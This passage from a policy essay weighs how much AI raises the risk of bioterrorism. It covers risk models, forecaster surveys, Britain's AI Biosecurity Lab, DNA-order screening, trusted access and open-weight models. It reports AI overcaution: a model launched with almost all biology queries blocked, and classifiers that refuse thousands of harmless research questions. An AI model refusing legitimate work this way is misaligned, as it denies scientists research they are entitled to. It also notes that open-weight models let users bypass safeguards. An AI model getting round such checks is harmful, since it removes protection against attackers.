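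In both scenarios he gives a release a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths per year rise from 2,000 to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helped attackers identify viruses likely to cause an epidemic, his central estimate of expected deaths would be 50,000 a year.

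### Which assumptions matter most

Most of this roughly sevenfold rise in risk comes from higher laboratory success rates among people without doctorates, especially science graduates. Their success rate rises 11-fold and their attempts double, so they contribute 22 times as much risk as before. The contribution of biologists with doctorates only doubles. The extra attempts alone could at most double the total risk.

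The 2025 laboratory trial is direct evidence on this assumption. The upper end of its confidence interval is about 7 extra successes in 100. Righetti's scenario requires 10 in 100 on a harder task, though it allows about a month longer. Models from mid-2025 had therefore very probably not reached the level he assumes. Newer models might have, but nobody has published a trial that would show it.

Righetti also estimates that, of attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help attackers who would otherwise stop after three to six months, as well as unusually persistent ones.

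Most of the increase comes from a higher chance of laboratory success, but the absolute level of risk depends just as much on how many people would try. Righetti's baseline rates, multiplied by the populations in the table, imply that two or three people worldwide each year would spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack. If the true number were a tenth of that, his estimates of the yearly risk and of expected deaths would also fall to about a tenth. He rates the public evidence as low on this number, on laboratory success, and on the chance that a release becomes an epidemic.

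Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were close to Righetti's, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But they were reviewing his work, so their figures are not an independent check on it. Their published interval for the AI scenario, 550 to 250,000 deaths, runs from the median of their low estimates to the median of their high ones. It therefore describes a typical reviewer's uncertainty and may understate how much the eleven disagreed.

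### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey that put a broader question to a larger panel of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who attend such workshops may worry more about the subject than other biologists do.

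The panel estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised this estimate for each of 13 things AI might be able to do by early 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

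Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the best team until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would then put the yearly risk at 1.5%, five times their starting figure.

There are good reasons not to take these estimates literally. Later in 2025, after o3's result was public, the same institute surveyed the 77 forecasters who predicted the outcome of the laboratory trial. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, although their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. This was a different panel from the first, but its answers show no sign of a fivefold rise. People seem to find a capability more alarming when they imagine it in advance than when it arrives and nothing terrible follows. Alternatively, the forecasters may have realised that a troubleshooting test measures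 less than its name suggests.

The first panel's median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the 1.5% it gave for AI getting a high score on a test, even though helping non-experts make a virus would be far more dangerous. The panel evidently thought that more capable AI meant more risk, but its estimates are too rough to rank one capability against another.

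In that same scenario, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept their most capable models off the open internet and made their refusals hard to get round, and if major economies made companies that sell synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), which may be the survey's most useful result for policy. The estimate is an opinion that assumes the measures work as intended, and it does not cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

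### What the laboratory trial changed

Parry and colleagues report that a quarter of the 77 forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasters who had predicted the trial's results most accurately had a somewhat lower median estimate, 0.18%.

Sixty-five of them answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable if they never thought novices using chatbots accounted for most of the risk.

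Their answers to a hypothetical question support the same conclusion. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would thus only slightly more than double the risk, which is what would happen if about a third of the risk depended on novices' laboratory skill (1 + 4 × ⅓ ≈ 2.3). Much of the rest could come from trained scientists, states and laboratory accidents, which the institute counts as "human-caused". By the same reasoning, the 1.42-fold benefit suggested by the trial's pooled analysis would raise the risk by about 14%.

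These figures therefore cover more than terrorism and are not directly comparable with Righetti's. He considers a smaller event, with 10,000 deaths instead of 100,000, but counts only deliberate attacks by very small groups.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

Another way to make warnings testable is to predict what the first attack will look like. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026 by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may happen. Its authors include the computer scientist Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members.

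Casper explained the paper's main expectations in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He thinks a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model (one that people can use only through its developer). For biology, the prediction would be wrong if investigators traced the first major attack to a closed model with strong safeguards. But after an attack, almost anybody would call the safeguards that had failed poor, so the prediction can be tested only if somebody decides beforehand which models count as well protected.

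Casper also says that something is "eventually going to happen" and that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". The first claim has no deadline, so no length of time without an attack could refute it. The second also covers cyberattacks, and Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because there is less open research on them and there has been no major incident. He cites the alleged ricin plot in India as a sign that "some amount of capability is there", although the plot is better evidence of intent than of capability.

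The paper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A toxin released in a single building could meet that definition. Casper could therefore turn out to be right within a year even if an engineered pandemic is no more likely than Righetti or the forecasters thought.

### Estimating something that has never happened

The most serious objection to all these figures is that nobody is known to have deliberately caused a pandemic, so forecasters have no past frequency, or base rate, to start from. They can also infer little from the absence of such an attack, because 25 years without one would be likely at very different levels of risk. If the yearly risk had been 0.3% over that period, the chance of seeing no attack would be about 93%. At 0.03% it would be 99%, and at 1.5% it would be 69%.

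Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than specialists did. The two groups came closest on natural pathogens, with medians of 1% and 0.85%. Both could consult the long history of natural pandemics, but they had to rely much more on judgement for risks without such a history, and there their estimates differed more.

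Experts' past predictions about terrorism don't help much either. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey, commissioned by the American senator Richard Lugar, in which specialists put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Whether such an attack happened depends on whether al-Qaeda's chlorine bombs in Iraq count. David Manheim told Transformer that people who study terrorism should begin by asking "why there is so little of it". The answer would help estimate one term in Righetti's formula, the share of people who would try an attack.

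Righetti and the first panel also gave their figures before the results of the laboratory trial came out, and before Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The trial suggests that Righetti's scenario was further off than benchmark scores implied in 2025, but later models may have brought it closer. Since his scenario excludes well-resourced groups, his figures would leave out much of the danger that Anthropic described.

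### Why a rough number can still help

The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A minister who declines to require safeguards because nobody can quantify the risk is in effect treating it as small. Righetti similarly argues that important decisions about AI will have to be made under uncertainty that further research cannot fully remove.

Describing the risk in words is not obviously safer than estimating it in numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates AI's effects on catastrophic terrorism with phrases such as "realistic possibility" and concludes that AI brings a "meaningful increase in expected harm". It sensibly warns that the true effect could be lower or significantly higher, particularly for biological attacks. But two officials could agree on a "realistic possibility" when one means 5% and the other 40%. If they wrote down numbers, they would see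 that they disagreed, and they could use Righetti's six factors to find out where.

How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the cost of the policy it is used to assess. Righetti equates the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his AI scenario with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. The low ends of his two intervals differ by only about 1,000 deaths, which at the same rate would be worth some $9 billion. If AI reached the level he imagines, a safeguard that removed most of the added risk for, say, $1 billion a year would be worth paying for at both the low and central estimates. A ban on releasing capable open-weight models might cost tens of billions of dollars a year in lost research and business, which could be justified at his central estimate but not at the low one. His range is therefore too wide to show whether such a ban would be worthwhile.

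Governments may be able to narrow the range more than outside researchers can. Righetti notes that national security agencies may have private data on how many people would try to cause an epidemic. All his results are directly proportional to the number he assumes.

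## Britain's biosecurity programme and other policy responses

In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative, although nobody has settled how much AI adds to the danger. Of this, £100 million will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The other £65 million will pay for disease surveillance and for countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to a further £200 million of in-kind support.

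### What the new lab will do

According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will use the most capable AI models to help Britain understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Its first tasks are to detect new threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Its partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and Dstl, the government's defence laboratory.

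The lab will be an independent non-profit. The Cabinet Office mentions no legal powers and gives no opening date, so as things stand the lab could not demand access to a model or delay its release. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as typical of Britain's strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments to study and use AI, while the EU regulates it heavily.

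The companies are contributing in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab can use the credits to run models, but not to pay virologists or equip a laboratory. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Unless philanthropists add more, as the government hopes, the lab's budget for staff and experiments will be much closer to £100 million than to the £300 million the government announced.

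### Which gaps in the evidence it could close

The government has not asked the lab to measure uplift. But the lab will have money for experiments and privileged access to the companies' strongest relevant models, which few outside researchers have.

A laboratory trial would need about 700 people to reliably detect a doubling of novices' success. At the 2025 trial's cost per person, it would cost about $8.7 million (£6.5 million). The lab could pay for that and have more than £90 million of its public money left.

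The AI Security Institute is better suited to run such a trial. It has already studied novices, and the government is giving it a separate £120 million. It also has no stake in the companies' gifts to the new lab. A lab that depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for its tools would find it harder to judge their products impartially.

The institute's access to models is not guaranteed, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that it has resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. Britain has not made such access a legal right. On 12 October the AI minister announced a separate set of measures, mostly about cyberattacks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute,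 a research organisation, complaining that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The biosecurity initiative also creates no new regulatory power and places no obligation on developers.

The lab's planned work could also measure how much AI helps defenders. Most uplift experiments measure only what AI might do for an attacker, so they cannot show whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a programme to use AI to improve disease surveillance and speed up the design of vaccines and treatments, and said it had formed more than 15 partnerships in the previous year, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

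Equal gains for both sides would still favour attackers, because they can choose when to act, while a better vaccine design saves nobody until a manufacturer has tested and produced the vaccine. Faster detection would narrow that advantage. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) describes a project in NHS hospitals that identifies respiratory infections by analysing the genetic material in patients' samples, which takes about seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. The lab could measure how much AI improves on results like these without handling anything resembling a weapon.

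### The limit set by the Biological Weapons Convention

The most realistic test of uplift would have volunteers try to make a working biological weapon, half of them with AI. This would be reckless and almost certainly illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Member countries must stop people on their territory from doing these things, so the ban applies to private researchers through national law.

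The Convention's ban depends on purpose and quantity, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine. A government could defend an uplift test as protective because its purpose is to measure a threat, but it could defend a weapons programme in the same way, and the Convention has no inspectors to check. Britain would be badly placed to make this argument because it has just presented evidence to the Convention's members that Russia broke the treaty.

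Researchers can lawfully test people on harmless substitutes, as the 2025 trial did. They could make such tests more realistic by having each participant work through a difficult but harmless project from beginning to end. They would still have to judge how well the result applied to a dangerous pathogen, and nobody could test large-scale production or release.

Nobody may legally run an experiment to prove that AI can help terrorists make a biological weapon, so direct evidence could come only from a real attempt. A government that waits for proof before acting is therefore waiting for such an attempt. According to the UK government, negotiators have provisionally agreed most of a set of proposals to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention before its 2027 review conference, though some disputes remain. A stronger treaty might make weapons programmes easier to expose, but the experiment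 would still be illegal.

### Safeguards and trusted access

Blocking dangerous answers is the most direct response to uplift, but most of the burden falls on biologists. Suppose that a developer receives a million biology questions a day, one of which comes from somebody planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones would block about 20,000 harmless questions a day and at most one dangerous one.

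The complaint that safeguards hamper legitimate research is therefore justified even when the classifier is good. It was especially justified in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The lost research could include work on vaccines and diagnostic tests, which would reduce the harm from an attack. In a report on AI and biology, the Belfer Center asks which policies could reduce catastrophic risk "without slowing legitimate biomedical innovation".

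Developers' main response to wrong refusals is trusted access, in which a company keeps its filters in place for the general public but lifts some of them for users whose identity and work it has checked. OpenAI will give the British lab this access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and Anthropic has promised the lab access too. If vetted users asked nine-tenths of the legitimate questions in the invented example, wrong refusals would fall from 20,000 a day to about 2,000.

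Students, new companies and scientists in countries where the developer does not sell its product would probably be overrepresented in the remaining tenth, because they are much harder to vet than people at well-known institutions in rich countries. A vetting scheme that shuts them out gives them a reason to hide their location, as some users in Anthropic's September cases may have done. Hiding it makes them harder to tell apart from weapons researchers.

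A company can also check a person's identity far more easily than their intentions. Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would presumably have passed an identity check. Trusted access is therefore better protection against novices than against insiders. Monitoring can help with insiders, but only if vetted users accept that the company may read their queries.

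All of this assumes that the filters work and are switched on. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate that safeguards and DNA screening could remove most of the added risk depends on the same assumption. But Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. In screening, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Because screening restricts access to physical material, it can stop someone regardless of what a chatbot has taught them.

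Suppose AI doubles attackers' chance of success, and screening stops four-fifths of the attackers who need synthetic DNA. Those attackers' chance of success would then be 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times what it would be without either. Screening can therefore more than offset the help AI gives, even if nobody has measured that help. The calculation covers only attackers who need to order synthetic DNA, so it does not apply to plant poisons such as ricin.

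The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Any benchtop synthesisers the buyers use (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) must block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised.

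A researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, a future president could revise it, and it does not bind privately funded buyers. Companies that screen carefully may have to compete with others that avoid the expense, which helps explain why large American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole market.

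Two bills in Congress would make screening of synthetic nucleic acid orders a legal requirement. The Senate version, which Republican Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to make all providers screen both orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to merge it with the House bill and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds unusual support for screening in both parties, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of the risk that companies will capture the regulator.

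Britain has guidance on screening but does not legally require it. In July 2026 Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office, said it would decide within a year whether to make screening a legal duty. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply.

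Screening costs suppliers money and delays some legitimate orders. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software missed some dangerous sequences, and the software's makers have since improved it. Imperfect screening can still be worthwhile, because an attacker who fears being reported to the FBI may not place the order. NIST's plan to test suppliers as well as their software should make the system more reliable if Congress funds it.

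### Duties to test and disclose

Laws that make developers test their models and publish the results are meant to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model unknowingly or hiding what it knows, but they do not directly stop an attacker.

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognised way to comply. Developers who sign it must examine risks including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are generally expected to get an outside evaluation. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

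California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, including by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York has passed a similar law. None of these rules defines how much uplift is too much, so the developers' own thresholds still matter a great deal.

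In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter system in a document written mainly for the US federal government. Large developers would publish a risk report every six months and a system card for each significantly more capable model. They would also have to give a qualified outside evaluator access to their best models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

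This would answer the main complaint about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, that no third party had checked the conclusion. A published disagreement would also be much more informative than another benchmark score. The proposal does not settle what should happen next. Anthropic offers options ranging from fines to a ban on new releases, and suggests that an agency might have to go to court to impose them. Its aim of limiting officials' discretion is sensible, but a lawsuit could easily outlast the few months in which a model is the best available.

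Anthropic has an interest in these rules, since it already publishes risk reports and system cards and its competitors might find the duties more burdensome. That is a reason to examine the details, not to reject the idea. The rules would cover a developer only if it used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and also either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. A company below both financial limits could therefore release a very capable model without any of these duties. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may become necessary, but only because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power.

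The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* warns the US government's testing centre that broad testing is expensive and could draw attention to less serious risks. It recommends starting with the worst outcomes, working out which AI capabilities could lead to them, and only then designing tests. This is good advice, because a law that required only more question sets would mostly produce more scores far above those of human experts. Governments would learn more if the law required funding for independent trials with people.

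### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for policy, because people who run them on their own computers can bypass the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw them after release. The developer also cannot limit access to trusted users, because anyone can download the models.

This irreversibility is the best argument for restricting the release of very capable models. A company that blocks too much in a closed model can correct the mistake the next day, as Anthropic has partly done by loosening its biology filters, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Even excellent protection on closed models would do little good if an attacker could download an equally useful open-weight one.

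Opponents of restriction reply that a model's risk should be judged against what an attacker could already get. If several similar models are public, withholding one more achieves little. A national ban also would not bind developers abroad, and a country that imposed one might lose its own open-weight developers while its residents kept downloading foreign models.

Open-weight models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a company. Scientists can use one where the leading closed products are not on sale, and independent researchers can study one without asking permission. For example, the AI Security Institute temporarily lost access to American models, but no foreign government could have stopped it from testing a model it had already downloaded. Some biologists also dislike the idea of a few companies deciding which research is too dangerous,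 and restricting open-weight models would give those companies more power.

Much of the dispute is about one quantity. Let *p* be the probability that a model would give attackers substantial help, *H* the harm if it did, and *s* the share of that harm that would not have happened anyway through other models. If *C* is what society loses when a developer withholds the model, withholding it is worthwhile when

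*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

If *p* is 20% and *H* is $10 billion, both invented values, the left side is $1.8 billion when *s* is 90% and $100 million when *s* is 5%. People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore disagree about whether to release it. *s* would be high for the first open-weight model to pass a dangerous level and close to zero for the tenth, so a restriction has to come early to achieve much.

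A reasonable middle course is to leave most open-weight models unrestricted and test the most capable ones before release, assuming that the developer's safeguards will not last. The developer would withhold a model only if it gave substantially more help than those already public. It would be hard to justify withholding a model no better than those in the 2025 laboratory trial, which found no significant benefit from using them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the AI Security Institute found effective for protein models, although further training could undo it.

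Anthropic's proposals would move some way in this direction. An agency could act if an evaluation found that a model, as released, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. Open-weight models have few lasting safeguards, so the same abilities could be acceptable in a closed model but not in an open one. This difference follows from the risk, but it would also benefit Anthropic, which sells closed models.

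### A false alarm or a late response

The invasion of Iraq showed how much harm a false alarm about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction can lead to. That harm came from the response to the alarm, and none of the measures discussed here is comparable to an invasion. If fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, biologists will have lost time, companies will have lost sales, and governments will have paid for tests that found little.

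Waiting for evidence before acting also carries risks, because the evidence comes late. The models tested in the 2025 trial were out of date before its results appeared. A government that acted only on completed trials would always be responding to models that most people had stopped using, and one that waited for an attack would act only after people had died.

A government should require stronger evidence for an expensive measure than for a cheap one. Luca Righetti values the extra deaths in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. On that figure, a measure that cost $1 billion a year and prevented half of the harm would be worth adopting if the chance of being in his scenario was above 2%. A measure that prevented the same amount but cost $30 billion a year would need a chance above 60%. The costs are invented and Righetti's figure is very uncertain, but the thirtyfold difference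 between the thresholds depends only on the costs. A finding that the scenario cannot be ruled out may therefore be enough to justify the first measure but far too little to justify the second.

Some measures would be worth having even if AI gave terrorists no help at all.

| Measure | Main cost | Value if AI gives terrorists no extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment | Public money | High, because natural outbreaks will continue |
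| Screening of DNA orders | Expense and delay for suppliers and customers | Moderate, because some attackers may already have the skill |
| Testing and disclosure | Staff, experts' time and some delay | Some, because good tests could show that other restrictions are unnecessary |
| Blocking with trusted access | Lost or delayed research | Very little |
| Restrictions on open-weight models | Lost research, competition and independence | Very little |

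The case is strongest for better surveillance and faster vaccines, because they would help with outbreaks whether or not terrorists ever use AI. In May 2026, for example, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Anthropic makes the same argument, and here it has little to gain from exaggerating the danger. The British lab's first tasks involve this kind of work, which is a good reason to start with them, even if they won't show whether AI already gives terrorists substantial help.

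The measures also differ in how quickly they can be introduced. A developer can tighten a classifier within days, so it can wait for somewhat better evidence as long as it keeps looking for it. Surveillance networks, stockpiles and vaccine factories take years to build, and DNA screening needs standards, verified software and a law before it covers everyone. Governments that want these defences in the early 2030s have to start before they know whether AI has increased the need for them.
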